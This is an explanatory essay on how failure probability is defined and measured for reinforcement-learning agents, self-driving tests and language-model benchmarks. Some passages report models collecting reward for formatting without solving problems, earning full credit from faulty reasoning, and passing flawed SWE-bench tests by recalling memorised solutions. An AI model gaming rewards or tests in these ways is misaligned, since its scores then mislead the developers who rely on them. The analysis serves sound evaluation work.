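Knox and colleagues' checks can be applied to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), in which simulated cars earn 1 point for reaching their goal, lose 0.75 for each collision, and can keep driving after a collision. Ignoring discounting, a car that crashes once and still arrives earns 0.25, which is more than the 0 a parked car earns. If a crash ended the drive, crashing would correctly score below staying parked, but driving would still earn more on average than staying parked if just over 0.75/1.75, or 43%, of drives reached the goal and the other 57% crashed.

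The reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) is stricter but still lenient. It also gives 1 point for the goal, but it draws the main part of the collision penalty at random from 0 to 3 and adds to the penalty for speed. Even with a draw of 3 and an extra point for speed, the indifference point is 80% if the crash ends the drive and we ignore the smaller reward terms.

Low indifference points don't mean that the trained cars crash this often, because the safe drive still earns the most if a car can reach its goal safely. The problem arises when driving safely has a drawback, such as a long wait at a junction. Some designers also want careless drivers in the simulation. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, randomise most of their reward weights and give them to the policy as inputs, to fill the roads with varied traffic. A reward that would make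 a car on sale too reckless may be fine for simulated traffic that is meant to be hard to predict.

Designers also have tools for catching such mistakes before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how to represent the car and its reward as machines with a few states each. Software can then search for counterexamples, such as a sequence of events in which other rewards make up for a loss of safety. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how closely a reward and discount factor together reproduce a person's preferences. The person can rank gambles as well as single outcomes, for example by comparing a guaranteed delay with a 99% chance of arriving and a 1% chance of crashing. Asking about gambles seems like the right approach, since a developer may find it easier to rank a few of them than to choose a penalty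 directly.

A pure failure reward doesn't pass the parked-car check either, because it has only two values and can't rank staying parked between crashing and a perfect drive. If failing to arrive counts as a failure, staying parked and crashing both score −1, so the car should always drive, however likely it is to crash. If only crashes count, staying parked scores 0, the same as a perfect drive, so the car never needs to move.

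### Limits on cost and limits on failure

One way out is to keep the reward for useful work and put a limit on crashes. The developer looks for the policy with the highest return among those that meet the limit, which can apply to either of two quantities:

- expected cost: E[C] ≤ d, where C is the total cost in a run, such as the number of collisions
- failure probability: P(run fails) ≤ δ

A limit on the expected total penalty is equivalent to a limit on failure probability if a failed run has a total penalty of exactly 1, a successful run has 0 and there is no discounting. Otherwise, the two limits can allow different policies. Suppose one delivery policy scrapes the wall once in 5% of its runs, and another scrapes it 20 times in 1% of its runs. The first averages 0.05 scrapes per run and the second 0.2. A limit of 0.1 on expected scrapes per run allows only the first policy, while a limit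 of 2% on the probability of any scrape allows only the second.

If every failed run has a cost of at least 1, the expected cost can't be lower than the failure probability. Limiting the average to 0.02 scrapes would therefore guarantee at most 2% failed runs, but it would also rule out the second policy, which fails in only 1%. The guarantee doesn't hold if failure means going over a budget. A policy with a cost of 0 in 51% of runs and 20 in the other 49% has an expected cost of 9.8, so it meets a limit of 10 on expected cost even though it exceeds 10 in nearly half its runs.

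Training usually enforces a limit by turning it back into a penalty. For a limit on failures, the algorithm maximises

J(π) − λ (p(π) − δ)

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the policy fails too often and falls when it fails less than the limit allows. λ works like the hand-set penalty K, except that the developer chooses an acceptable failure rate and training looks for the price. This can be hard to get working. *Think in Blocks* (2025) uses four multipliers to balance a language model's accuracy against the length of its reasoning, and reports that the resulting training objective was too complex and unstable in practice.

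A limit also provides no incentive to fail less often than allowed. If the hospital allows 1% of runs to fail, the careful policy meets the limit with 0.05%. But the hospital would get a higher return by picking a policy at random before each run, with a 39% chance of picking the fast one. This raises the failure rate to the full 1% allowed and the average return from 95.96 to about 96.75. A developer who wants as few failures as possible should minimise them directly, or keep lowering the limit until the loss of return becomes unacceptable.

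### Passing a threshold

In some tasks a run fails because its total reward is too low, as with the robot arm in Song and Schneider's definition that has to pass a threshold by a given time. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, maximises the probability that the return reaches a threshold ρ. The method adds one number to the state, the return still needed. After each reward r, this number falls by r. The agent gets a new reward of 1 when the remaining amount reaches zero and 0 at all other times, so a standard algorithm can maximise the chance of success. (This simple version assumes that the original rewards are never negative, since otherwise a run could pass the threshold and then drop below it again.)

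Farhi's main example is finding a route through a road network with a time limit. The state is the current junction i and the remaining time t, and the best probability of arriving on time is

v_i(t) = max_j ∫₀ᵗ p_ij(w) v_j(t − w) dw

Here j is the next junction, w is the travel time to it, and p_ij gives the probabilities of different travel times. The driver picks the road with the best chance, averaged over how much time will be left on arrival at j.

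The best route can depend on how much time is left. Suppose the delivery robot can use a corridor, which always takes 28 seconds, or a lift, which is equally likely to take 20 or 60 seconds. The corridor is faster on average, and with 30 seconds left it is always fast enough. With 25 seconds left, the corridor is always too slow, but the lift has a 50% chance of being fast enough. A policy needs the time left as an input to choose correctly in both cases.

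Discounting is also a problem here, because Farhi's general equation multiplies the next step's probability by γ. The result is a true probability only when γ is 1, as in the routing example. With γ at 0.99, certain success 100 steps away would get a probability of 37%.

The objective also stops guiding the agent once success is impossible. By the definition of failure, a robot that has already missed its deadline scores 0 whether it delivers the parcel a minute late or damages it. This is a good reason to keep some of the original reward.

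Other methods reward an agent for the margin by which it meets a requirement. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, specify a task as a tree of smaller requirements, such as reaching one place before another while avoiding a third. Each run gets a score that is positive if it meets the specification and negative if it doesn't, and the size of the score is the margin. The agent's main reward at each step is the change in this score. These changes add up, so apart from a fixed starting amount, the return is the final score, scaled and discounted, minus penalties for safety violations.

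They prove that the probability of meeting the specification is at least E[U]/U*, where U is the final score after those adjustments and U* is its highest possible value. A policy that maximises return is certain to meet the specification if actions have predictable results and the specification is achievable from every starting point, but it may not be if chance affects the results.

Suppose one policy scores 1 in 90% of its runs and −0.01 in the rest, while another always scores 0.2. The first has the higher average, about 0.9, even though it fails one run in ten and the second never fails. With U* at 1, the bound guarantees the second policy a success rate of only 20%, although its real success rate is 100%. Large margins on successful runs outweigh failures in the average, as faster deliveries did for the hospital's robot.

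### Language models and checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, language models learn from questions with checkable answers, and the reward is often already a success indicator. A program gives 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The expected reward is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the training questions, so maximising it minimises the failure rate on those questions, as long as the checker is reliable.

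Partial credit can reward a model even when it fails. *Physics-R1* (2026) compares a 0-or-1 reward for physics problems with a five-part reward. The five-part reward gave points for mathematical formatting that a model could produce without solving the problem, and the paper recommends the 0-or-1 reward.

Not every training algorithm maximises the average success rate, even with the same 0-or-1 reward. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms maximise

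E_x[ h(t_x) ]

where t_x is the model's probability of answering question x correctly and h is an increasing function. Which function it is depends on how the algorithm weights each sampled answer.

REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, maximizes the success rate itself. Rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own correct answers, maximizes roughly the logarithm of the success rate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used to train DeepSeek-R1, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question and divides the difference by the rewards' standard deviation. This maximizes roughly the arcsine of the square root of the success rate. The table shows how much a small improvement in the success rate on a question raises each algorithm's objective, relative to REINFORCE.

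| | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate h(t) | t | log t | 2 arcsin √t |
| Value of improvement at 1% success | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Value of improvement at 50% success | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Value of improvement at 99% success | 1 | 1.01 | 10 |

Only REINFORCE's objective is the average success rate. For example, one model might answer two questions correctly 99% and 30% of the time, while another answers each correctly 66% of the time. The second model has the lower average failure rate, 34% against 35.5%, but the first scores higher on GRPO's objective because it is nearly perfect on one question.

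Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate. They also point out that the choice wouldn't matter if a model could learn to answer every question perfectly, because perfect answers would maximize all the functions. It matters for a model with limited capacity, which may have to get worse at some questions to get better at others.

A success indicator also measures nothing but success. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same expected reward as one that gives many different correct answers. This may help explain why training with such a reward often makes a single attempt more accurate but reduces the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct, sometimes below that of the original model.

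The usual remedy is a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the original model. As β approaches zero, the ideal solution is the original model with its wrong answers removed and the relative frequencies of its correct answers unchanged. But a real model usually can't reproduce that exactly, and Dymetman argues that a small β then pushes it towards a few correct answers. In a toy example with three correct answers, one candidate is right 93% of the time and keeps almost the original mix, while another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. If β is small enough, the second candidate scores higher. It does fail less often, so a developer who also wants variety has to specify that separately.

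The same is true of sound reasoning and honest confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) explains that the reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer from faulty reasoning earns the full reward. *SanSi* (2026) describes a similar problem for a model that gives a probability for each option. With a 0-or-1 reward, the model does best by putting all its probability on one option, however unsure it should be. Subtracting the probability it gave its chosen answer from the reward fixes this, because overconfidence then lowers the expected reward.

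A model also learns very little from a 0-or-1 reward once failures are rare. GRPO scores each answer by how far its reward is from the average for that question, so if every sampled answer is correct, all the scores are zero and the question has no effect on training. A model that fails 0.1% of the time will get every answer right in 99.2% of groups of eight. The scores are also all zero when every answer is wrong. As Davis and Recht note, a model can't learn from its correct answers if it never produces any.

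## What should count as a failure?

Like the parked car, the delivery robot can avoid every collision by not moving, so a run also has to count as failed if the robot doesn't deliver the parcel. This requires a limit on time, battery charge or some other resource, because a robot that hasn't delivered yet might still do so later.

The time limit can also be too strict. If a route takes 40 seconds at a safe speed and the limit is 30, a careful policy fails every run, while a reckless one succeeds whenever it stays upright.

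### One log, several failure rates

Suppose the hospital has a log of 1,000 deliveries. The robot fell in 4 of them, scraped a wall in 12 and exceeded a ten-minute limit in 24. In another 6, a visitor walked into the robot while it was standing still. No delivery had more than one of these problems.

| What counts as a failure | Failed runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 4 | 0.4% |
| Falls and scrapes | 16 | 1.6% |
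| Falls, scrapes and late deliveries | 40 | 4.0% |
| All of these, plus collisions caused by visitors | 46 | 4.6% |

The highest rate is more than eleven times the lowest, although the policy and the runs are the same. The rates also depend on the thresholds chosen. If only 8 deliveries took longer than twelve minutes, raising the limit from ten minutes to twelve lowers the third rate from 4.0% to 2.4%. Scrapes need a threshold too, since someone has to decide whether brushing against a curtain counts.

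Whether to count the visitors' collisions depends on what the failure rate is for. A hospital that wants to know how often deliveries go wrong should count them. A developer comparing two policies may prefer to leave them out, because they make the policies look more alike. If visitors hit the robot in 0.5% of runs under either policy, counting those collisions raises the fast policy's failure rate from 2.5% to about 3% and the careful policy's from 0.05% to about 0.55%, so the fast policy appears to fail about five times as often instead of fifty.

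A robot's policy can affect how often people hit it. A robot that stops suddenly in a busy corridor will probably be hit from behind more often than one that slows down gradually, even if the person behind was walking too close. It seems safer to count every collision and report separately how many were the robot's fault.

The failure indicator also ignores severity. Suppose a new policy halves the late deliveries from 24 to 12 but doubles the falls from 4 to 8. The number of failed runs in the third row drops from 40 to 32, so the new policy looks better, even though most hospitals would probably prefer the old one. The hospital can instead set separate limits, such as 3% for late deliveries and 0.1% for falls. It then needs a way to choose between two policies when each does better on a different type of failure.

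### A goal and a safety budget

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, combine the goal and the safety requirement in one indicator. They consider a company that buys a policy from a supplier and can't look inside it. The company can only send it observations and see which actions come back. A run τ gets the mark

F(τ) = 1 if the policy misses the goal or Σ_t C(s_t, a_t) > d, and 0 otherwise

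where C is the safety cost of each step and d is the total cost the company allows, called the safety budget. GS and colleagues argue that separate measures leave loopholes. An agent can avoid all safety violations by ending the run immediately, and another can reach its goal every time while routinely breaking the safety rules.

GS and colleagues tested the definition on three tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments that record safety costs separately from rewards. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. In SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal, a car and a simpler robot have to reach goals without entering hazardous areas. They trained one policy per task with each of four algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that maximise return. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian also adjust a penalty during training to keep the safety cost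 below a limit.

Each policy then made 10,000 runs in each test setting, with a safety budget of 100. To pass, it needed a failure probability of at most 5%, with a margin for sampling error. The table shows some of the results without noise.

| Task | Algorithm | Missed the goal | Exceeded the budget | Either | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyCar | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | Fail |
| SafetyCar | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | Fail |
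| SafetyCar | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | Fail |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | Fail |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | Pass |
| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | Pass |

Of the twelve policies, nine would pass if only the goal counted and five if only the safety budget counted, but just two pass the combined test. A buyer who checked only the goal would pass the TRPO policy on SafetyAnt, although it exceeds the safety budget in nearly every run. The overruns are expected, since plain TRPO ignores safety costs in training.

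The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyCar would pass separate tests for missing the goal and exceeding the budget, but it fails the combined test. It rarely does both in the same run, so its combined failure rate is nearly the sum of the two separate rates. The observed combined rate is 4.6%, but the margin for sampling error raises it to 5.1%, above the 5% limit. Two separate limits of 5% would allow up to 10% of runs to fail.

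These results describe twelve particular policies. With only one training run per algorithm and task, they don't show which algorithm is generally safer.

### Noise and the size of the budget

GS and colleagues also added random noise to the policies' observations. For the PPO policy on SafetyCar, the lower of two noise levels raised the share of runs that missed the goal from 0% to 70.1%. The share that exceeded the safety budget fell from 19.5% to 14.6%, and the combined failure rate was 74.5%. A team that tracked only safety costs would have concluded that noise made the car safer. The same level of noise in the car's actions left the combined failure rate almost unchanged, at 19.6%.

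Noise doesn't always lower the safety cost: the same observation noise raised the share of runs in which the PPO-Lagrangian policy exceeded the budget from 3.7% to 18.5%. In both cases, the noise mostly hurt performance on the goal, which a count of safety violations doesn't measure.

The size of the safety budget can also determine whether a policy passes. GS and colleagues recalculated the TRPO-Lagrangian results for budgets from 25 to 1,500. The table shows upper estimates of the failure probability under small, bounded disturbances to observations and actions, each averaged over nine levels of disturbance.

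| Safety budget | SafetyCar | SafetyAnt | SafetyPointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46.4% | 79.5% | 47.5% |
| 50 | 22.0% | 37.6% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 250 | 2.3% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% |

With a 5% limit on the probability of failure, the SafetyCar policy fails at a budget of 100 and passes at 250. All three policies fail badly at a budget of 25, even though 25 was the cost limit in training. This is probably because the training limit applies to the average cost, which can stay within the limit even if many runs exceed it. On SafetyAnt and SafetyPointGoal, the average cost without noise was also slightly over the limit, at just under 30.

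Judging the policies at 100 therefore allows them four times the cost they were trained to stay within. That may be reasonable, but nothing in the tasks makes 100 the right limit. A buyer has to know what a unit of cost means, such as one time step inside a hazardous area, and decide how many units are acceptable.

### Starting from the harm

If a task has a reward function but no stated goal, a developer can count a run as failed when its return is below a threshold, as Song and Schneider do for a robot arm. But the threshold keeps the trade-offs built into the reward. Suppose the delivery robot loses 10 points for scraping a wall, and a run succeeds if its return is at least 50. A 35-second delivery with a scrape earns 55 points and succeeds, while a 55-second delivery without one earns 45 and fails. If avoiding a scrape matters more to the hospital than saving 20 seconds, it should set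 separate requirements for scrapes and delivery time.

Safety engineers start from the harm they want to prevent. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control and not just as the result of broken parts. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then identifies the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. The analyst uses these hazards to derive constraints that the system must satisfy.

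*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to learned policies, using the example of a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It lists four losses: death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone, and mission failure. Because mission failure is on the list, a drone that stays on its launch pad fails without a separate rule against doing nothing. The hazards are flying too close to an obstacle, not reaching the destination, and not recovering from an excessive manoeuvre. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second, and leave the package within 0.5 metres of the target.

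Ordinary STPA examines each control action in a system, but a neural network has no separate parts for steering or braking. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission into three stages (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and test each one separately. For obstacle avoidance, they look for four kinds of mistake: not avoiding an obstacle, swerving when nothing is there, acting at the wrong time, and acting with the wrong strength or for the wrong length of time.

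The drone flew the obstacle-avoidance stage 20 times at each wind speed, with a single tree in the way. It got past the tree in every run in still air and in a wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate was 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18.

All 20 runs in still air succeeded, even though the drone violated the minimum distance of 0.25 metres. Counting only crashes and missed destinations as failures therefore gives a failure rate of zero for a policy that violates a safety constraint. With a cluster of three trees, the drone violated the minimum distance several times and the success rate fell to 90%.

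Senczyszyn and colleagues don't count the drone's violations of the minimum distance in still air as losses. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided the obstacles are like those in training. This is hard to reconcile with their constraint. A minimum distance is useful because real flights include gusts and sensor errors, so a drone that breaks it in still air has less room for error when the wind picks up. Before training the drone further, they do add a penalty for flying too close.

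Counting hazards as failures usually gives a tester more failures to learn from than counting only collisions. But each hazard threshold is a guess about what leads to harm. If 0.1 metres of clearance is enough, a limit of 0.25 metres will count harmless flights as failures.

### What regulators count on the road

For years, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, the times when someone or something switched off the autonomous mode. The state dropped this requirement in rules adopted in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the count included precautionary and routine interventions, so it gave no meaningful information about safety. The count also depended on how cautious the test drivers were, so a company could lower it by telling them to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous without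 improving the car.

Companies must now report a narrower event, which the rules call a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. It counts only if the test driver takes over in response. Stakeholders asked for the change, partly to avoid reporting many harmless takeovers.

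The new definition is closer to what people mean by a failure, but it's harder to check. Anyone watching can see that a driver has taken over, but someone has to decide whether a malfunction caused the takeover. If the manufacturer decides, it has an incentive to call an intervention precautionary.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists two other new measures, hard braking and vehicle immobilizations. Immobilizations apply only to driverless vehicles and involve manual intervention, such as someone getting in to drive or a remote driver taking over. A driverless car can get stuck in a junction without hitting another vehicle, and a crash count would miss that failure.

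Traffic violations are another kind of failure that may not involve a crash. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The reports each manufacturer must file depend on its permit and on whether its vehicles need a driver, so totals from different companies may not be comparable. The state also requires data on miles travelled, which is needed to turn the counts into rates.

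The federal government's main count is still of crashes. A US Department of Transportation order, last amended in April 2025 (effective June 16), requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance and meet specified criteria. The count therefore leaves out cars that run a red light without hitting anything.

Even crash counts can be disputed. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, notes that companies had sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, and vice versa, so some crashes counted against the wrong kind of system. Fault is also open to dispute. In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, Marsh (2026), the chief executive of Robo Shepherd, asks the regulator to change the order, objecting that its definition of "crash" includes many events that manufacturers can't influence. The objection is fair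 when another driver hits a stationary car, but less fair if the car had just braked hard for no reason.

A regulator could count only injuries as failures, which matter more than dented bumpers and are harder to dispute. But injuries are rarer than crashes, so estimating their rate takes many more miles of driving. They also depend on luck, since the same mistake may injure someone on a busy street but not on an empty one.

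### Who decides whether a run failed?

Someone or something still has to apply the written definition to each run, and software engineers call this judge a test oracle. In a simulator, the oracle can be a few lines of code, because the program has the exact position of every object. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, gives the example of a spaceship that starts at a high altitude with little fuel. The oracle checks whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel.

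Sometimes nobody can say exactly what the correct result is, which software engineers call the oracle problem. One response is metamorphic testing, which compares two related runs instead of judging one. For example, if a tester doubles the gravity, the spaceship should use more thrust. In general, the tester chooses a relation of the form

r_in(x, y) ⟹ r_out(P(x), P(y))

where x and y are two inputs and P(x) and P(y) are the program's behaviour on them. If the inputs are related in the first way, the behaviour should be related in the second.

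If the relation is correct, a violation shows that something is wrong, but not which of the two runs was wrong. Two runs can also satisfy the relation and both fail, since the spaceship could use more thrust under higher gravity and still crash both times. Metamorphic testing is therefore useful for finding faults, but the share of pairs that violate a relation isn't a failure probability.

Researchers can't read a real robot's exact state as they can in a simulator, so they have trained programs to recognise failures from camera images and the robot's behaviour. These programs can miss failures or flag successful runs as failures.

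*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a failure detector for robots that learned by imitating people. It raises an alarm when the robot's recent observations differ from those in successful runs and, at the same time, the policy's candidate actions vary widely. The detector needs no examples of failure and sets its thresholds from 50 successful runs on each simulated task and 10 on each real one.

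On average across five tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel, one type of threshold caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs as failures. Another type caught 72% of failures and wrongly flagged 16% of successful runs.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a detector called Sentinel that catches over 97% of failures. One part checks whether the robot's plans change erratically from moment to moment. The other is a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. Agia proves an upper limit on false alarms from the first part, but only for runs that resemble the successful runs used to set its threshold. The limit may not hold in a new room or with an unfamiliar object.

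Both detectors are meant to raise an alarm while the robot is still working. Judging a finished run should be easier because the outcome is visible, so a detector built for that would probably make fewer mistakes. But even a small error rate can matter when failures are rare.

### How wrong marks bias the failure rate

Let p be the true failure probability, m the share of failures that the oracle misses, and f the share of successful runs on which it raises a false alarm. The measured failure rate is then, on average,

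q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the failures that the oracle catches, and the second is the successes that it marks as failures. The table shows what someone would measure if they used FIPER as the oracle and it had its average error rates.

| True failure probability | Measured with 9% misses and 35% false alarms | Measured with 28% misses and 16% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35.1% | 16.1% |
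| 1% | 35.6% | 16.6% |
| 10% | 40.6% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 63.0% | 44.0% |

If failures are rare, the measured failure rate depends almost entirely on false alarms. Improving the policy tenfold, from a true failure rate of 1% to 0.1%, changes the measured rate by only about half a percentage point. Misses have a much smaller absolute effect. With no false alarms and 9% of failures missed, a true rate of 1% would be measured as 0.91%.

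A tester who knows the error rates can solve the equation for p:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

But the tester has to know the error rates very accurately. Suppose the true failure probability is 1% and FIPER's more sensitive threshold gives a measured rate of 35.56%. With the correct false-alarm rate of 35%, the formula gives 1%. A tester who believes the false-alarm rate is 34% would get 2.7%, and one who believes it is 36% would get −0.8%, which is impossible.

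Comparing two policies is easier if the oracle has the same error rates on both. The difference between their measured failure rates is then the true difference multiplied by 1 − m − f. The ranking stays correct as long as m + f is below 1, but the measured gap may be very small. For the fast and careful delivery policies, true rates of 2.5% and 0.05% would be measured as 36.4% and 35.0%.

But the detector's error rates may differ between the two policies. If the detector was trained on the fast policy's successes, it may treat the careful policy's slow turns as unusual and raise more false alarms. A difference of 2 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would be enough to reverse the ranking.

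Having a person check every alarm would be better. If the person is always right, this removes the false alarms and leaves a measured rate of p(1 − m). The person can then check a random sample of the remaining runs to estimate how many failures the detector missed. With FIPER's more sensitive threshold, someone would have to check over a third of all runs, which is tedious but less work than watching them all.

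### Code that passes the tests

Coding benchmarks for language models have automatic oracles, and recent audits show how often these oracles are wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source Python projects. For each task, a model reads a description of the problem and changes the code. The task counts as solved if the new code passes hidden tests.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four software maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing whether each was written by a person or a model. About half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept, after adjusting for inconsistency among the reviewers. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. They also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and revise their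 work.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which almost anyone would call a failure. Other changes worked but were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Whether that is a failure depends on the user. Someone who needs a script to run once may not care, but a maintainer who has to read the code for years probably will.

The human reviewers weren't a perfect oracle either. METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. This adjustment assumes that the reviewers have a false-alarm rate of 32% and never miss a failure. If they also accept some bad changes, the adjusted rate is too high.

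OpenAI found errors in the opposite direction. It audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models didn't solve consistently, and at least 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The share for the whole benchmark could be much lower, since OpenAI chose tasks that the model had trouble with. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be flawed.

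In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another, the description covered only one problem, but the tests checked three because the original programmer had fixed all three at once. Some models passed such tests because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one, its reasoning showed that it remembered the missing detail from the software's release notes.

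METR's reviewers found this problem much less often. In the 27 tasks where they looked at changes that the tests had rejected, the tests had rejected a good change in only one. The two results are hard to compare because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, whereas METR looked for rejected solutions that its reviewers would accept. Those reviewers also turned down about a third of the human changes that had been accepted.

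OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct work, and others have tests that check too little and accept incomplete work. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The model's 19.7% failure rate therefore includes an unknown number of wrong rejections and omits an unknown number of real failures that the tests accepted.

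### Is a yes-or-no mark still easier to specify than a reward?

A supporter of failure probability could accept all these problems and reply that a reward function is harder to get right. The designer of a reward has to give every event a number and keep the numbers in proportion. To define failure, the hospital only has to say which runs are unacceptable. A nurse who has never heard of reinforcement learning can say that a fall is a failure, but probably couldn't say how many seconds of delay would be as bad as a fall.

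The case for a pass/fail threshold is convincing for falls, crashes and stranded cars, where most runs clearly fail or clearly succeed. It's less convincing for safety costs, lateness or code quality, where the threshold also sets a trade-off. A ten-minute limit makes a delivery that takes 9:59 a complete success and one that takes 10:01 as bad as a fall, so the designer has chosen to count one late delivery the same as one fall, perhaps without noticing.

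People may also disagree more about a yes-or-no decision than about a grade when a case is borderline. METR's reviewers rejected 32% of the human changes that projects had already accepted, but rated about 85% of those changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. They seem to have recognised that most of the work was good, and disagreed with the original decision over the last few details.

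A failure definition is easier to change than a reward used in training. If the hospital has kept its logs, it can recalculate the failure rate under a new definition without retraining the policy. This also makes it easy to pick a definition that makes the policy look good after seeing the results, so the hospital should choose the main definition beforehand and use the others to check how much the choice matters. For the TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyCar, any budget from 250 to 1,500 gives an average estimate of around 2%, so a buyer who would accept any of these budgets doesn't need to choose one. But a buyer who is unsure whether the budget should be 50 or 250 can't yet tell whether the policy is good enough, and more test runs won't help.

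## Where does the test distribution come from, and what if it is wrong?

Even if everyone agrees that only falls count as failures, the failure rate still depends on the test distribution. The hospital's fast delivery policy fails in 2.5% of runs when 5% of the floors are wet and in 15% when 30% are. The hospital has to find out which scenarios its robot will meet and how often, or borrow scenarios from someone else and judge how well they match its own.

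### Four sources of scenarios

The easiest source of test scenarios is a simulator's random generator. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) used RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, to run five policies on 20 tasks, with 50 randomised scenes for each policy and task. A generator can produce as many scenes as needed, but a programmer chooses how often each kind appears. If it puts a bottle anywhere on a table with equal probability, the far corner counts as much as the spot where people usually leave bottles.

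Records of real use can show how often each situation occurs, as long as they cover enough time and the future resembles the past, but they can still be a biased sample. Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, includes crash data among the sources of simulated scenarios for certifying automated vehicles. Crash data shows where human drivers go wrong, but a self-driving car may have trouble in situations that people handle easily, which rarely appear in crash reports. Records also depend on the policy in use at the time, so the hospital's logs of a slow robot won't show how visitors react to a fast one.

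A tester can also vary one disturbance at a time over a grid of values. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) disturb a delivery drone by hiding part of what it observes, adding noise to its sensors and actions, delaying its inputs or changing its surroundings. The noise levels in *CORE-RL* form a similar grid. Testing over a grid is a good way to find weaknesses. The RLQP drone succeeded in only 55% of runs in heavy wind, and adding wind to its training raised the rate to 95%.

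But a grid has no natural weights, so the failure probability depends on the weights we choose. Before that retraining, the drone's failure rates in winds of 0, 2.25, 4.5, 9 and 18 metres per second were 0%, 0%, 5%, 45% and 60%. Weighting the five speeds equally gives a failure probability of 22%. If they account for 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% of real flights, it is about 3.2%.

The fourth source is a catalogue of scenarios written for an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is approved to operate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains one for fully automated vehicles, which includes lane changes, turns across traffic, vehicles that cut in, crossing pedestrians, motorway entries and toll stations. Manufacturers must use the listed scenarios relevant to their vehicle's domain. They must also generate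 others to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, from recorded data or by having experts work out what could go wrong.

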